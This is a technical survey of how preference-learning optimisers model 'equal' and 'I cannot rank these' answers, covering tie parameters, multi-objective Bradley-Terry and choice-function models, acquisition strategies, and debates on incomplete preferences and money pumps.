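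Whichever model the program uses, it needs a value for the tie parameter, and a short session contains few ties to estimate it from. If nobody has reported a tie, the best-fitting threshold is zero, even if the person would report one in the next round. A prior on the parameter prevents such extreme estimates. The utilities also need a prior, since an option that has won every comparison can have an infinite best-fitting utility. According to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014), Rao and Kupper's model has this problem, as does the original Bradley-Terry model, and a small penalty on the fit removes it. In an optimiser, the Gaussian process already serves as a prior on the utilities.

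If the summariser's output is partly random, the program could also show two texts written with the same settings. The model gives them the same utility, so the share of "equal" answers directly estimates how often people answer "equal" when two options have the same utility. Showing the same text twice would be a poor substitute, because people recognise duplicates, as almost everyone did with identical gambles in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment.

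A wrong threshold distorts the utilities, but it can be detected from the number of ties. Suppose that A is twice as strong as B and θ is 2, so that A wins 50% of answers, B wins 20% and 30% are ties. The table shows the results when the program fixes θ at another value and fits the strengths.

| Assumed θ | Estimated strength of A relative to B | Predicted ties | Actual ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
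| 1.1 | 1.6 | 4% | 30% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 6.3 | 60% | 30% |

If the threshold is too low, the program fits the ties by estimating the options' utilities as too close together. If it is too high, the program exaggerates the gap between them to fit how often people named a winner. The designer can detect either mistake by grouping pairs by predicted difference in utility and comparing the predicted and actual shares of ties in each group.

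A learned threshold is hard to interpret without this check. When Erarslan and colleagues fixed the random error at a quarter and then four times its usual size, regret hardly changed (0.022 and 0.019 on Branin, compared with 0.020). They suggest that the learned threshold partly made up for the wrong setting. This makes the search robust, but a large threshold may then reflect a mistake elsewhere in the model rather than an insensitive person. The threshold may also change with the screen, so a program should estimate it again after changing the buttons.

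Another warning sign is that people repeatedly call a pair equal when the model predicts a large difference. If such pairs come mostly from one kind of task, the task may be causing the ties, as easy questions did in Tang and colleagues' study of chatbot rankings. Both standard models use a single tie parameter for all tasks, and a separate one for each task would fit these answers better. If the options in these pairs differ greatly in several qualities, the person may not have meant "equal".

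### Recording "I cannot say" as a tie

Suppose the program assigns a 50% probability to summaries A and B having the same utility and 50% to A's being 3 higher. It uses Rao and Kupper's model with θ = 3, so the probability of a tie is 50% if the utilities are equal and 11% if A's is higher. If the reader cannot rank the pair and the program records a tie, the probability that the summaries are equally good rises from 50% to 81%. A second such answer raises it to 95%.

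As with an even split, the program pulls the scores of two very different summaries together, although she never said they were equally good. If the program also learns the threshold, these false ties raise it. The model then predicts that she will overlook small improvements that she notices easily, such as the one from A to A+.

Erarslan and colleagues mention such cases, including a taster who prefers the spices on one piece of toast but finds it less crusty, and operators who cannot separate two samples because both are "poor in different ways". Their model records both as indifference. The small-improvement test could distinguish these cases from real ties, but a likelihood with three outcomes would need a fourth to represent the difference.

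## Modelling the answer "I cannot rank these"

In 2026, Drago and colleagues proposed the multi-objective Bradley–Terry model, a likelihood that includes all four outcomes. They wrote it for experts who compare two courses of behaviour, but it works the same way for two designs. They label the answer "I cannot rank these" as "incomparable".

### Four scores

The model gives each option a hidden utility for each objective, which is a quality the person cares about, such as brevity or faithfulness. For each pair, it subtracts the second option's utilities from the first's and uses the differences to score the four possible answers.

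| Answer | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Better | Half the sum of the differences |
| Worse | Minus half the sum of the differences |
| Equal | α |
| Incomparable | γ × spread + β |

The spread is the standard deviation of the differences times the square root of the number of objectives. With two objectives, it is the gap between the two differences divided by √2. The indifference parameter α sets how readily the person answers "equal", and the incomparability parameter β does the same for "incomparable". The conflict sensitivity γ sets how much a larger spread favours "incomparable". A softmax turns the four scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all four results.

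The spread measures conflict because it is zero when the first option leads by the same amount on every objective, and grows as that lead varies more between objectives. If the option leads by 2 on one objective and trails by 2 on the other, the average difference is zero, but each difference is 2 away from that average.

The table gives the probabilities for two objectives with γ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.

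| Differences | Better | Worse | Equal | Incomparable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 2) | 73% | 1% | 16% | 10% |
| (0, 0) | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| (2, −2) | 5% | 5% | 8% | 82% |
| (1, 1) | 47% | 6% | 29% | 17% |
| (3, −1) | 13% | 2% | 8% | 78% |

A model that only adds up the objectives cannot distinguish the second row from the third, because the differences sum to zero in both. Davidson's model, the special case with one objective and no "incomparable" answer, has this limitation.

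The last two rows show what happens if the first option in those pairs improves by 1 on both objectives. If the options were equal, "better" rises from 22% to 47% and becomes the most likely answer. If they were in conflict, "better" rises only from 5% to 13%, and "incomparable" remains by far the most likely answer. The model therefore reproduces the small-improvement test.

The model also implies a complete ranking, because the odds of "better" against "worse" depend only on the sum of the differences. Conflict between the objectives affects whether the person chooses, but not which option she favours when she does. At (3, −1) she answers "better" about seven times as often as "worse". If people really answer this way, a program that drops both "equal" and "incomparable" can still estimate the total utility correctly, and loses only the information about where the objectives conflict. But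 someone with no settled way of trading brevity against faithfulness may not have a total utility to estimate.

### A lead on one objective only

Suppose the first option leads by 2 on one objective and matches the second option on the other. The person has no reason to hesitate, yet with the parameters above the model gives "incomparable" a probability of 46% and "better" only 31%. This happens because the spread depends on how much the differences vary, whether or not they have opposite signs. A larger lead makes the problem worse, because each extra unit adds 0.71 to the score for "incomparable" and only 0.5 to the score for "better".

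Drago and colleagues prove that with two objectives, a γ below 0.71 avoids this problem. "Better" is then more likely than "incomparable" whenever the first option is ahead on at least one objective and behind on none. With γ at 0.5, the probabilities in the example become 40% for "better" and 30% for "incomparable".

With more objectives, γ also has a lower limit, because if it is too low, "incomparable" is no longer the most likely answer in some strong conflicts. The permitted range for three objectives is 0.31 to 0.61. No value is permitted for four objectives, where both limits are 0.58, or for any larger number.

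### Finding the best fit

No model that meets Drago and colleagues' basic requirements has a convex loss for all four answers. In their own model, with the parameters of the first example, the loss for "incomparable" is 0.20 when the differences are (2, −2) or (−2, 2), but 1.54 at the midpoint, (0, 0). A program that improves its fit step by step may therefore stop at a local optimum, where every small change makes the fit worse but a distant solution is better.

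In this model, only the "incomparable" answers cause the difficulty, because each leaves open which option is ahead on which objective. Ten of them could have up to 1,024 combinations of explanations. Drago and colleagues show that with two objectives, and utilities that are weighted sums of known features, far fewer combinations are possible when there are many answers. The loss is convex within each combination, so a program can minimise it for each one and keep the best result. They leave an efficient method for three objectives as an open problem. Starting the fit from several random points and keeping the best result is simpler, but it does not guarantee the best fit.

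Drago and colleagues also give an upper bound on the error in the predicted answers when the program stops at a local optimum. The bound has two parts. The first shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. The second is proportional to how often people answer "incomparable" and does not shrink as more answers are collected. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound.

### What the answers reveal about the objectives

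Unlimited answers about sufficiently varied pairs would determine the total utility, apart from a constant that cancels out of every comparison, but not every hidden utility. With two objectives, they would also determine the separate utilities, except for which objective is which and the scale of the conflict between them.

The scale is ambiguous because the program can offset a change in it by changing γ. Differences of (2, 0) with γ = 1 give exactly the same four probabilities as differences of (3, −1) with γ = 0.5, so we cannot tell from the answers alone which description is right. With (2, 0), the first option is at least as good on both objectives, whereas with (3, −1), each option is better on one.

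Drago and colleagues therefore fix γ in advance, at or above the person's true value. This makes the objectives look more alike than they are, so the program may miss some extreme trade-offs. With two objectives, any option it finds by weighting the learned objectives is still best under some weighting of the true ones. Setting γ too low is riskier. If the true differences are (2, 0) with γ = 1 and the program assumes 0.5, it may keep the second option as a reasonable compromise even though the first is simply better.

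With three or more objectives, the program cannot recover the separate utilities. For example, differences of (2, 0, −2) have the same sum and spread as differences of about (1.15, 1.15, −2.31), so they give the same probabilities. Comparing more pairs does not help, because rotating all the options' utilities together can leave every pair's sum and spread unchanged. A learned "objective" may then be a blend of brevity, faithfulness and tone that matches nothing the person has in mind.

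The program must also know how many objectives there are. Drago and colleagues think this is reasonable because an engineer usually knows which criteria matter, such as speed and safety for a driverless car. The assumption is less reasonable for posters or photo colours, where people often cannot list what they care about.

### The grid-world example

Drago and colleagues illustrated these results with a simulated agent that moves around a grid of 25 cells. In the first version, one objective was to reach the bottom-right corner and the other was to stay near the top row, so the two often conflicted. A synthetic expert compared 5,000 pairs of 20-step routes, and the researchers repeated the experiment ten times.

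With two objectives, the program recovered the reward for the corner almost exactly and the reward for the top row up to a constant. The researchers then added two obstacles and a third objective of avoiding the cells next to them. This time, the learned objectives showed the kind of blending the theory predicts. Those for the corner and the top row included part of the penalty for being near an obstacle, and the one for the top row also rewarded the corner.

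The example used a synthetic expert whose answers came from the same model that the program fitted, and the researchers gave the program the true value of γ. The program also had 250 times as many comparisons as a session of twenty rounds provides. The example therefore shows which parts of the utilities the model can recover when its assumptions hold, but not whether people answer according to those assumptions.

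### Evidence from people

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, studied how real people respond when they are undecided. Participants answered 15 questions about which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependants. One group of 60 people had to choose a patient, and another group of 62 could also answer "flip a coin", which they did 30% of the time.

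| Treatment of the answers | Share for the more popular patient |
| --- | --- |
| Forced choice | 83% |
| Coin flips dropped | 89% |
| Coin flips split evenly | 77% |

Splitting the coin-flip answers evenly gave the popular patient a significantly smaller share than the forced choices did. The two groups would match only if about 71% of the coin-flip answers went to the popular patient. Many people who asked for a coin flip may therefore have leaned towards one patient rather than considering the two equal.

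The answers left after dropping the coin flips did not match the forced choices either, but this result is harder to interpret. Participants probably asked for a coin flip most often on the questions with the closest votes. Dropping those answers gives the easier questions more weight, which by itself would raise the popular patient's share. Participants may also have chosen the coin flip to avoid responsibility for the decision, a motive that matters less when someone compares two summaries.

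McElfresh and colleagues proposed several models of indecision, each with a different cause: the options are too close, both are bad, both are good, or their features conflict. In the conflict model, the score for choosing an option is its smallest lead on any feature, and the score for "undecided" is a fixed threshold. This model also predicts indecision when the features don't conflict. If one option leads by 2 on one feature and ties on the other, and the threshold is 0.5, the model predicts that the person will be undecided 59% of the time.

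### Marking every acceptable option

The choice-function methods mentioned earlier let a person mark every option she would accept. A choice function gives the accepted options from each possible set of options. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* describes a simpler version of the model that Benavoli and colleagues proposed in 2021.

Each option again has several hidden utilities, each with its own Gaussian process. A person rejects an option if another option in the set beats it on every utility. For two options and two utilities, let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the first option's leads and σ the amount of error in her judgement. Then

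P(she accepts only the first) = Φ(Δ₁/σ) × Φ(Δ₂/σ)

P(she accepts only the second) = Φ(−Δ₁/σ) × Φ(−Δ₂/σ),

and the remaining probability goes to accepting both. With σ = 1, the probability of accepting both is 4% when the leads are (2, 2), 96% when they are (2, −2), and 50% when they are (0, 0).

For a larger set, let D(c, r) be the probability that an accepted option c beats a rejected option r on every utility. The likelihood of the person's answer is the product of two kinds of factor:

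- for each pair of accepted options, the probability of accepting both
- for each rejected option r, 1 − (the product of 1 − D(c, r) over all accepted options c).

The second factor is the probability that at least one accepted option beats r.

Suppose the reader of the three summaries accepts A+ and B and rejects A. If the hidden utilities were her marks for brevity and faithfulness, this answer would have a probability of only 42%, because A+ and A have the same mark for faithfulness and the model therefore gives A+ only a 50% chance of beating A on it. If the hidden utilities were instead the two weighted averages from earlier, with brevity weights of 0.4 and 0.6, each multiplied by five, the probability would be 95%. The program can therefore fit her answer well, but the utilities it learns may be blends of her criteria.

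### Tests with simulated choices

The 2023 paper tested the model on five datasets with three measured outputs each. One dataset records the roughness, strength and elongation of 3D-printed parts. The researchers treated the outputs as the utilities of a simulated person, who chose one of two options if it was better on all three and otherwise accepted both.

The researchers compared the choice model with an ordinary preference model, which has a single utility and requires a winner for every pair. When the simulated person accepted both options, the researchers picked the winner either by a majority of the three outputs or at random. The table gives the accuracy on pairs held out from training.

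| Dataset | Choice model | One utility, majority winner | One utility, random winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3D printing | 90% | 84% | 74% |
| EDM | 88% | 83% | 84% |
| Jura | 91% | 87% | 84% |
| Slump | 91% | 93% | 83% |
| Vehicle | 93% | 89% | 80% |

The choice model did best on four of the five datasets. The comparison with random winners may exaggerate its advantage, since no model can predict a random winner in the test data. The simulated person also followed the choice model's rule, so the results do not show how well the model would predict real people's choices.

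Unlike Drago and colleagues, Benavoli and colleagues estimate the number of utilities from the answers. They fit the model with one utility, then two, then three, and so on, and each time estimate how well it would predict each answer if fitted only to the others. They keep the number that gives the best predictions. This method found the correct number, three, on each of the five datasets.

Short sessions give less information. In the 2021 paper, a simulated person with two utilities chose from sets of three options, and the researchers repeated each test ten times.

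| Number of answers | Runs that found two utilities | Accuracy with one utility | Accuracy with two utilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 4 of 10 | 20% | 32% |
| 50 | 6 of 10 | 23% | 51% |
| 300 | 10 of 10 | 30% | 72% |

The method never stopped at one utility in these tests when the simulated person had more than one. When the person had only one, the method correctly found one in all ten runs, with just 30 answers. A session of twenty rounds may therefore be enough to show that one utility does not fit, but probably not how many are needed.

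Readers can try these models with prefGP, a Python package for learning from both preferences and choices, which is cited in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024).

### One "undecided" answer or two

A person who accepts both of two options may be indifferent between them or conflicted about them. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) used simulations to test how much a program loses when it cannot tell indifference from conflict. Each option had five known features, and the program had to learn how important each feature was to a simulated person. The person was indifferent if no important feature favoured either option, and conflicted if important features favoured different options. The program chose its own questions, up to 100 per person, and the researchers repeated the test for 40 sets of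 feature weights.

A program that used both answers learned much faster than one that dropped them. It also usually learned faster than a program that received a forced choice every time, even though the forced choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The exception was when the simulated person was undecided about nearly everything. Merging the two answers into a single "undecided" made almost no difference. The program could also learn how readily the person became indifferent or conflicted, with little loss of speed.

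The single answer probably worked well because the program knew the features. If two options are almost identical, an undecided person is probably indifferent, and if each is much better than the other on some feature, she is probably conflicted. An optimiser that knows only a summariser's settings cannot infer this as easily, because small changes in settings can change the text a lot. Separate answers are therefore likely to be more useful for such an optimiser than these simulations suggest.

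### Asking about each objective separately

The program can also ask which summary is briefer and which is more faithful. Drago and colleagues list several similar systems, including a version of preferential Bayesian optimisation with one comparison per objective, and a system that collects separate judgements of how helpful and how harmless a language model's answers are.

The program can then fit an ordinary Bradley–Terry model for each objective, so every loss is convex and each learned utility corresponds to a named objective. The person has already read both summaries, so answering a second question about them should take much less time than comparing a new pair. Some objectives, such as word count, need no question because the program can compute them.

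Separate answers about each quality do not show how a person weighs the qualities against each other. A reader who accepts any weight on brevity between 0.4 and 0.6 prefers C, with 6 marks for each quality, to A, with 7 for brevity and 3 for faithfulness. Asked about each quality separately, she would say that A is briefer and C is more faithful. A program with only those answers would leave the pair unranked, although she can rank it easily. Separate questions also miss any quality that the designer did not think of.

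| | Four answers about a pair | Marking acceptable options | One question per objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separates ties from conflicts | Yes | No | Yes, if each question allows a tie |
| Objectives | The designer fixes the number | The program can estimate the number | The designer names them |
| Fitting | May stop at a local optimum | Needs an approximation | Convex loss for each objective |
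| Overall preferences | Yes | Yes | Only with an extra question |

When the designer can name the main objectives, it is probably best to ask about each one and add an overall question with four answers. The separate answers identify the objectives, and the overall answers show which trade-offs the person is willing to make. If nobody can name the objectives, only the four answers and the acceptable sets are practical of the three methods.

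### When "I cannot say" means ignorance

Drago and colleagues model only conflicts between objectives, not missing information. The choice-function model represents both in the same way, with several utilities. This may be enough to predict answers, but an optimiser also has to decide whether to show the person more information.

Recording ignorance as conflict gives the program false evidence. Suppose the program assigns equal probability to differences of (0, 0) and (2, −2) between two summaries. With the parameters from the first example, an "incomparable" answer raises the probability of conflict from 50% to 79%. If the reader gave that answer only because she had not seen the article, the increase is unjustified. Adjusting β does not solve this, because the program would still treat each such answer as evidence of conflict.

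The safest approach is to ask her the follow-up question suggested earlier about why she cannot choose, and to record "incomparable" only if she says that she knows enough and that each option is better in its own way. If she needs more information, the program should provide it, ask again and use only the second answer. If she does not want to spend time on the comparison, the program should leave the answer out of the likelihood.

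If the program cannot ask the follow-up question, it can assume the same chance for every pair that she lacks the information. If that chance is 30%, the probability of "I cannot say" becomes 0.3 plus 0.7 times the model's probability of "incomparable". The same answer then raises the probability of conflict only to 66%. The designer could estimate the chance from a pilot study that includes the follow-up question. It probably varies between pairs, though, because people more often lack information about technical articles than about simple ones.

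### Testing the model on held-out answers

A four-answer model has enough parameters to fit a short session well even if its account of conflict is wrong, so a better test is to fit it to some of the answers and predict the rest. Drago and colleagues held out 20% of their comparisons for testing. In a session of twenty answers, that would leave only four to test on, so it is better to leave out one answer at a time and refit the model each time. If the same pair appears more than once, the program should leave out all its answers together, because otherwise the model may just repeat an answer it was fitted to.

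Accuracy is a poor measure when "incomparable" is rare. If a person gives that answer 10% of the time, a model that never predicts it can still be right 90% of the time. A model that raises the probability of "incomparable" from 10% to 40% on exactly the right pairs has learned something useful, but its accuracy doesn't improve if it still gives "better" a probability of 45%. The average log probability the model gives to the person's actual answers does increase.

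The designer should compare this score with the scores of simpler models. One predicts the overall frequencies of the four answers for every pair. Another has a single utility with fixed scores for "equal" and "incomparable", so it covers all four answers but ignores conflict. If the model with several utilities doesn't predict better than the single-utility model, the session provides no reason to use several. The designer can also group the held-out pairs by their predicted probability of "incomparable" and check whether people gave that answer about as often as predicted.

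The small-improvement test is a more demanding check. The program learns from the reader's answers about A and B and about A+ and A, then predicts how she will compare A+ with B. If she is in conflict, "incomparable" should still be the most likely answer, whereas a model that recorded her first answer as a tie would predict that she prefers A+. One person's session has room for only a few such triples, so the designer would need to collect them from many people in a pilot study. The pilot would also test whether the model's account of conflict fits real answers, which the simulations by Drago, Benavoli, Flanigan and their colleagues cannot do.

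## Choosing the next question and the final answer

Modelling "equal" and "I cannot rank these" improves a search only if it changes which designs the program shows next or which it returns at the end. Many acquisition functions use neither answer. A popular one, the knowledge gradient, scores a question by how much the answer is expected to improve the design that the program would recommend. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, derived an exact formula for applying it to comparisons. Their version allows only two answers, so it does not account for the chance that the person will not choose.

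### After a non-choice

Whether to repeat a pair that someone has just failed to rank depends on why she did not choose.

| Reason | What to show next | Repeat the pair? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indifference | A design different enough for her to notice | No |
| Ignorance | The missing information | Yes, once she has it |
| Incomplete preference | Improvements to each option, or a compromise between them | No |
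| Lack of curiosity | A quicker comparison, or an offer to stop | Only in a quicker form |

Ou and colleagues suggest that after a person answers "equal", the acquisition function should avoid exploiting the region around those two designs. This makes sense if both designs are poor, but if they are the best two so far, the program would abandon its most promising region. Ties are also common near the best design. Suppose utility falls by the square of the distance from the best settings, and the person doesn't notice differences below 0.04. Every design within a distance of 0.2 then seems as good as the best one. The program should take a larger step than that, or perhaps stop.

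Erarslan and colleagues' program accounts for ties when choosing the next design. It estimates the probabilities of all three answers, then picks the design whose answer should give the most information about the highest achievable utility. An almost certain answer, whether a tie or a win, gives little information, so the program tends to pick designs that differ from the previous one by about the smallest amount the person can notice. Over a broad range of thresholds, this search had lower average regret than when the simulated person noticed every difference.

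The program must also decide how many new designs to show. Erarslan and colleagues tested three strategies with EUBO: comparing two new designs, one new design with the previous one, and one new design with five earlier ones. Comparing two new designs worked best when only the person's judgements took significant resources. Comparing one new design with the previous one worked best when producing a design took about as many resources as judging it, and making several comparisons per design helped when production took most of the resources. Comparing a new design with several earlier ones may also help because a person who cannot rank it against one of them may be able to rank it against another.

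Ou and colleagues propose two opposite policies for regions where preferences are incomplete, but they tested neither. The program could avoid these regions to reduce uncertainty in its data, or explore them more to support creativity. Avoiding them means asking fewer questions, but it can miss good compromises. For example, the reader who cannot rank A against B may prefer a moderately brief and moderately faithful summary, C, to both. If settings between those of A and B might produce such a summary, it is worth asking at least one question about them.

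The program can also search both branches, improving A in some rounds and B in others. She can easily answer questions within a branch, such as whether A+ is better than A. But the program then searches each branch less deeply. If sixteen rounds remain after the initial four, two branches get eight rounds each, and three get about five each.

*Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes a program that considers several candidate preference archetypes, each with its own typical weights, and assumes that one of them describes the person. Some of its questions help identify the archetype, others narrow down the weights within it, and a combined rule balances the two aims.

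This works well if she has a complete ranking that the program has not yet learned. But if one archetype favours brevity and another favours faithfulness, the question that best separates them is a comparison like A against B, which someone with incomplete preferences cannot rank. If she answers "I cannot rank these", such a program should keep both archetypes and ask only questions that refine each one.

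### Searching for undominated options

If a person leaves some pairs unranked, the search can aim for the undominated options instead of a single best one. According to Benavoli and colleagues, the most common acquisition function for this is expected hypervolume improvement when a program can measure several objectives directly. With two objectives, the hypervolume is the area covered by the pairs of scores that at least one design found so far matches or beats.

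For example, if the marks for brevity and faithfulness are the two utilities, A+ and B together cover an area of 36. Adding C raises this to 45, while adding A changes nothing because A+ already covers it. The program tries the designs with the largest expected increase in area, and never has to choose between A+ and B.

Benavoli and colleagues applied the same aim to utilities learned from sets of acceptable options. In their tests, the search reached the same results as one given the simulated person's true utilities. But learned utilities have no natural zero, so a designer who uses hypervolume must choose where each scale starts, and that choice affects how much weight the program gives extreme designs.

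Audiffren and Ralaivola (2016) pursued the same goal in *Decoy Bandits Dueling on a Poset*, with a finite list of options and noisy comparisons. They assumed that people choose at random when a pair is unranked, so each option wins half the time. Two options of almost equal utility also win about half the time each, so no number of forced choices can prove that a pair is unranked rather than extremely close. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) calls this the main challenge for such searches.

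To tell nearly equal options from unranked ones, Audiffren and Ralaivola compare each option with a slightly worse version of the other, which they call a decoy. If A and B are nearly equal, A should reliably beat a degraded B. If they are unranked, A and the degraded B should be unranked too, so choices between them remain random. This is the small-improvement test with one option made worse instead of better. The decoy must not be too bad. They give the example of a film at a resolution of 32 by 24, which would lose to any other film, whatever its genre.

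The paper's formula allows up to about 110 comparisons for the test to reach at least 95% confidence in the result for one pair, even if an option beats its own decoy 90% of the time. The number of comparisons needed to find all the undominated options grows with the number of options and with the size of the largest group in which every pair is unranked.

If people can reliably report that they cannot rank a pair, the search needs far fewer questions, because one such answer can replace dozens of forced choices. Audiffren and Ralaivola's second method collects options that the person can rank against each other, finds the best of them, discards everything she can rank against it, and repeats the process with what remains. With the three summaries, it might start from A, find that she prefers A+ to A and cannot rank B against either, and return A+ and B after three questions.

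Other methods let the designer specify which trade-offs count as improvements. *Vector Optimization with Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (2021) and *FraPPE* (2025) do this with a cone, a set of changes that count as improvements from any starting point. For a reader who accepts any weight on brevity between 0.4 and 0.6, with the rest on faithfulness, gaining three marks for faithfulness and losing one for brevity is an improvement, but gaining five for brevity and losing four for faithfulness is not, because it raises the weighted score under some of her weights and lowers it under others. These methods take the cone as given, whereas a human-in-the-loop optimiser usually has to learn it from the person.

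### Returning more than one design

Drago and colleagues note that with several objectives, usually no single option is best on all of them, so the goal becomes finding the set of undominated options. For the three summaries, the program would return A+ and B and leave out A. Returning only A+ would mean choosing it over B, a choice the reader had not made.

The list can become too long to be useful. Suppose there are twenty designs whose qualities vary independently, and one design dominates another only if it is better on every quality. On average, 3.6 of the designs are undominated with two qualities, 7.3 with three, 11 with four and 14 with five, so with five the program would eliminate only about six designs.

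The list is shorter if the program also learns which trade-offs the person accepts. When C is available, the marks alone leave A+, B and C on the list, and restricting the weight on brevity to between 0.4 and 0.6 reduces the list to C.

A design may also be on the list only because the program knows too little about it. Audiffren and Ralaivola's first method keeps every option not yet shown to be clearly worse than another, so its early lists contain all the undominated options and some others. Benavoli and colleagues' model can estimate the probability that a given group of designs is exactly the undominated set. After a short session, many designs may have a moderate chance of belonging to that set, and the program should distinguish these from designs that the person has compared and could not rank.

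Audiffren and Ralaivola tried their first method on 159 films, each with at least 50,000 ratings. For each comparison, they picked a random user who had rated both films and counted the film that user rated higher as the winner, breaking ties at random. The method returned *Pulp Fiction*, *Fight Club*, *The Shawshank Redemption*, *The Godfather* and the fifth episode of *Star Wars*. Three of these were also among the five films with the highest average ratings, but that list included both the first and second *Godfather* films.

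The greater variety of genres, which they take as a sign that the method works, is weak evidence because nobody knows which films are truly undominated. An even split between users also does not show that any one person could not rank the films, since the users may disagree or find the films equally good. The example does suggest that a list of undominated options can be more varied than a list of top scorers.

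The simplest way to finish is to let the person pick from a short list. She may be able to choose A+ or B without preferring it to the other, because she needs only one summary and either is acceptable. If the list is long, the program could show three or four very different designs and describe what each does best. She could then ask for more like the one she finds most promising.

If the program has to pick, it needs a rule that the person knows about. One rule scores each design under the weighting least favourable to it and picks the design with the highest score. For weights between 0.4 and 0.6, the lowest score is 5.0 for A+ and 4.6 for B, so the rule picks A+. Another rule minimises the most she could lose by not having the other design. This also favours A+, which trails B by at most 0.4, while B trails A+ by up to 1.4. Both rules are reasonable, but each adds a judgement about risk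 that she did not supply, so the program should not record the result as her preference.

### Drifting to a worse design

A program can make a search worse without acting against a stated preference. For example, it might keep a current design and replace it with a new one unless the person prefers the current design.

1. The current design is A+ and the program shows B. She cannot rank them, so the program moves to B.
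2. The program shows A. She cannot rank it against B either, so the program moves to A.
3. The program stops and returns A, although she prefers A+ to A.

The opposite rule, which replaces the current design only if the new one wins, prevents this loss but can miss an improvement. If the program searches only near its current design, it may be able to reach A+ from B but not from A. It would then stay at A, because B never wins.

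Decision theorists use sequences like these in money-pump arguments. Someone who trades A+ for B and then B for A ends up with something worse than she started with. She might even pay a small fee for each trade. Some conclude that rational preferences must be complete, since a person who ranked B against the other two would refuse at least one of the trades.

In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue from missed gains instead. Their example is the two friends sharing a pizza, who both prefer pepperoni to mushroom but disagree about anchovy. Suppose that on 50 evenings they start with mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on another 50 they start with anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. One friend vetoes the first swap and the other vetoes the second, so they eat mushroom on 50 evenings and anchovy on the other 50.

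If they agree beforehand to accept both swaps, they eat anchovy 50 times and pepperoni 50 times, which both prefer. If one swap is offered more often than the other, they can randomly decline some of those offers to keep the amount of anchovy the same. They then act as if they ranked pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them.

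Elliott Thornley, whose proposal for AI systems that accept being shut down relies on incomplete preferences, replied in the comments that the friends could avoid the loss without completing their preferences. They would need a rule that considers whole sequences of trades. Under Thornley's Caprice rule, an agent rejects any sequence if another available one leads to an outcome that is at least as good under all its utility functions and better under at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the remaining sequences.

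With the three summaries, the rule means that someone who has given up A+ for B will not then choose A. Someone who has A, and knows that moving to B will make A+ available, will not end up with A. In both cases, she can still choose freely between A+ and B.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* states a related rule formally and proves that an agent following it avoids sure losses and does not pass up sure gains. The proofs cover both agents that know what their choices will lead to and agents that know only the probabilities. Incomplete preferences alone therefore do not force anyone into a loss, but a person who ignores earlier and later options can still suffer one.

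Wentworth replies that the Caprice rule gradually completes the agent's preferences. After trading A+ for B, the agent always refuses to trade B for A, just as it would if it preferred B to A. Wentworth makes a similar objection to the formal rule, under which an agent first picks a plan and then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* answers this with the example of a mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule heads for the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that does not show that it preferred hay, because it could equally well have picked the water. Wentworth replies that for some purposes, such as controlling an AI system, only the later behaviour matters. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether complete preferences means making no arbitrary choices at the start or behaving consistently afterwards.

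The paper also proves limits on how far the rule can complete preferences when new options appear unexpectedly, as they do in a design search. Suppose we can sort the options into groups so that the agent can rank two options exactly when they are in the same group. Then its choice will always remain arbitrary among at least as many options as there are groups. The three summaries meet this condition, with A and A+ in one group and B in the other. But if we add C and the reader accepts weights between 0.4 and 0.6, no such grouping exists, because she can rank C against both A and B but cannot rank A against B.

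This dispute matters less for an optimiser than for an agent whose trades are final, because an optimiser can save every design and go back to A+ at any time. Before it finishes, it only needs to check that the person does not prefer an earlier design to the one it is about to return. If it has only estimated that A+ is better than A, it can confirm this with one question.

Acting as if the person preferred B to A is also harmless, provided that the program does not add that preference to its data. The program refused A because A+ was available earlier, not because she ranked B above A. If it recorded the refusal as her answer, the model would use a false ranking to predict her preferences for other designs.

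### When to stop

Searches often continue until it is nearly certain which design is best. Such a search may never end if the person cannot rank the two leading designs. It would be better to stop when several new designs in a row have not changed the list of undominated ones, and to let the person stop earlier if she is satisfied.

In practice, some loops fail to reach a satisfactory result. In *The Human in the Infinite Loop*, Ou, Buschek and colleagues (2022) studied a program that simplified 3D models by removing polygons. In each round, people rated four versions from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent), or gave a 0 to skip a faulty one. The program turned the ratings into comparisons and used preferential Bayesian optimisation to adjust nine settings.

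| | Field study | Laboratory study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 2 professional artists | 20 people, mostly without 3D experience |
| Searches that used ratings | 134 | 200 |
| Average number of rounds | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Satisfactory results | 16 (11.9%) | 97 (48.5%) |

The artists used the program in their daily work for three months and started 549 searches. They ended 415 of these in the first round without asking for any optimisation, so the success rate of 11.9% covers only the other 134. If the first versions were often good enough, this rate understates how useful the program was. The laboratory tasks used simpler models, and the participants seemed easier to satisfy than the artists.

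In the laboratory, the average rating rose significantly in only four of the 79 searches that lasted at least four rounds. This evidence against improvement is weaker than it looks, because people who were satisfied early had already stopped. The test also cannot detect a trend in a search of only four rounds, since even an unbroken rise or fall would occur by chance 8% of the time.

In interviews, the artists gave several reasons for inconsistent ratings. One artist had rated two identical versions of a head 4 and 1 in the same round, and he admitted that he tended to rate one version in each round as terrible. He also said he sometimes changed his objective during a search, for example to favour visual quality over a smaller model. The other artist gave top marks to a wheel with a fault on its back because he had seen only the front.

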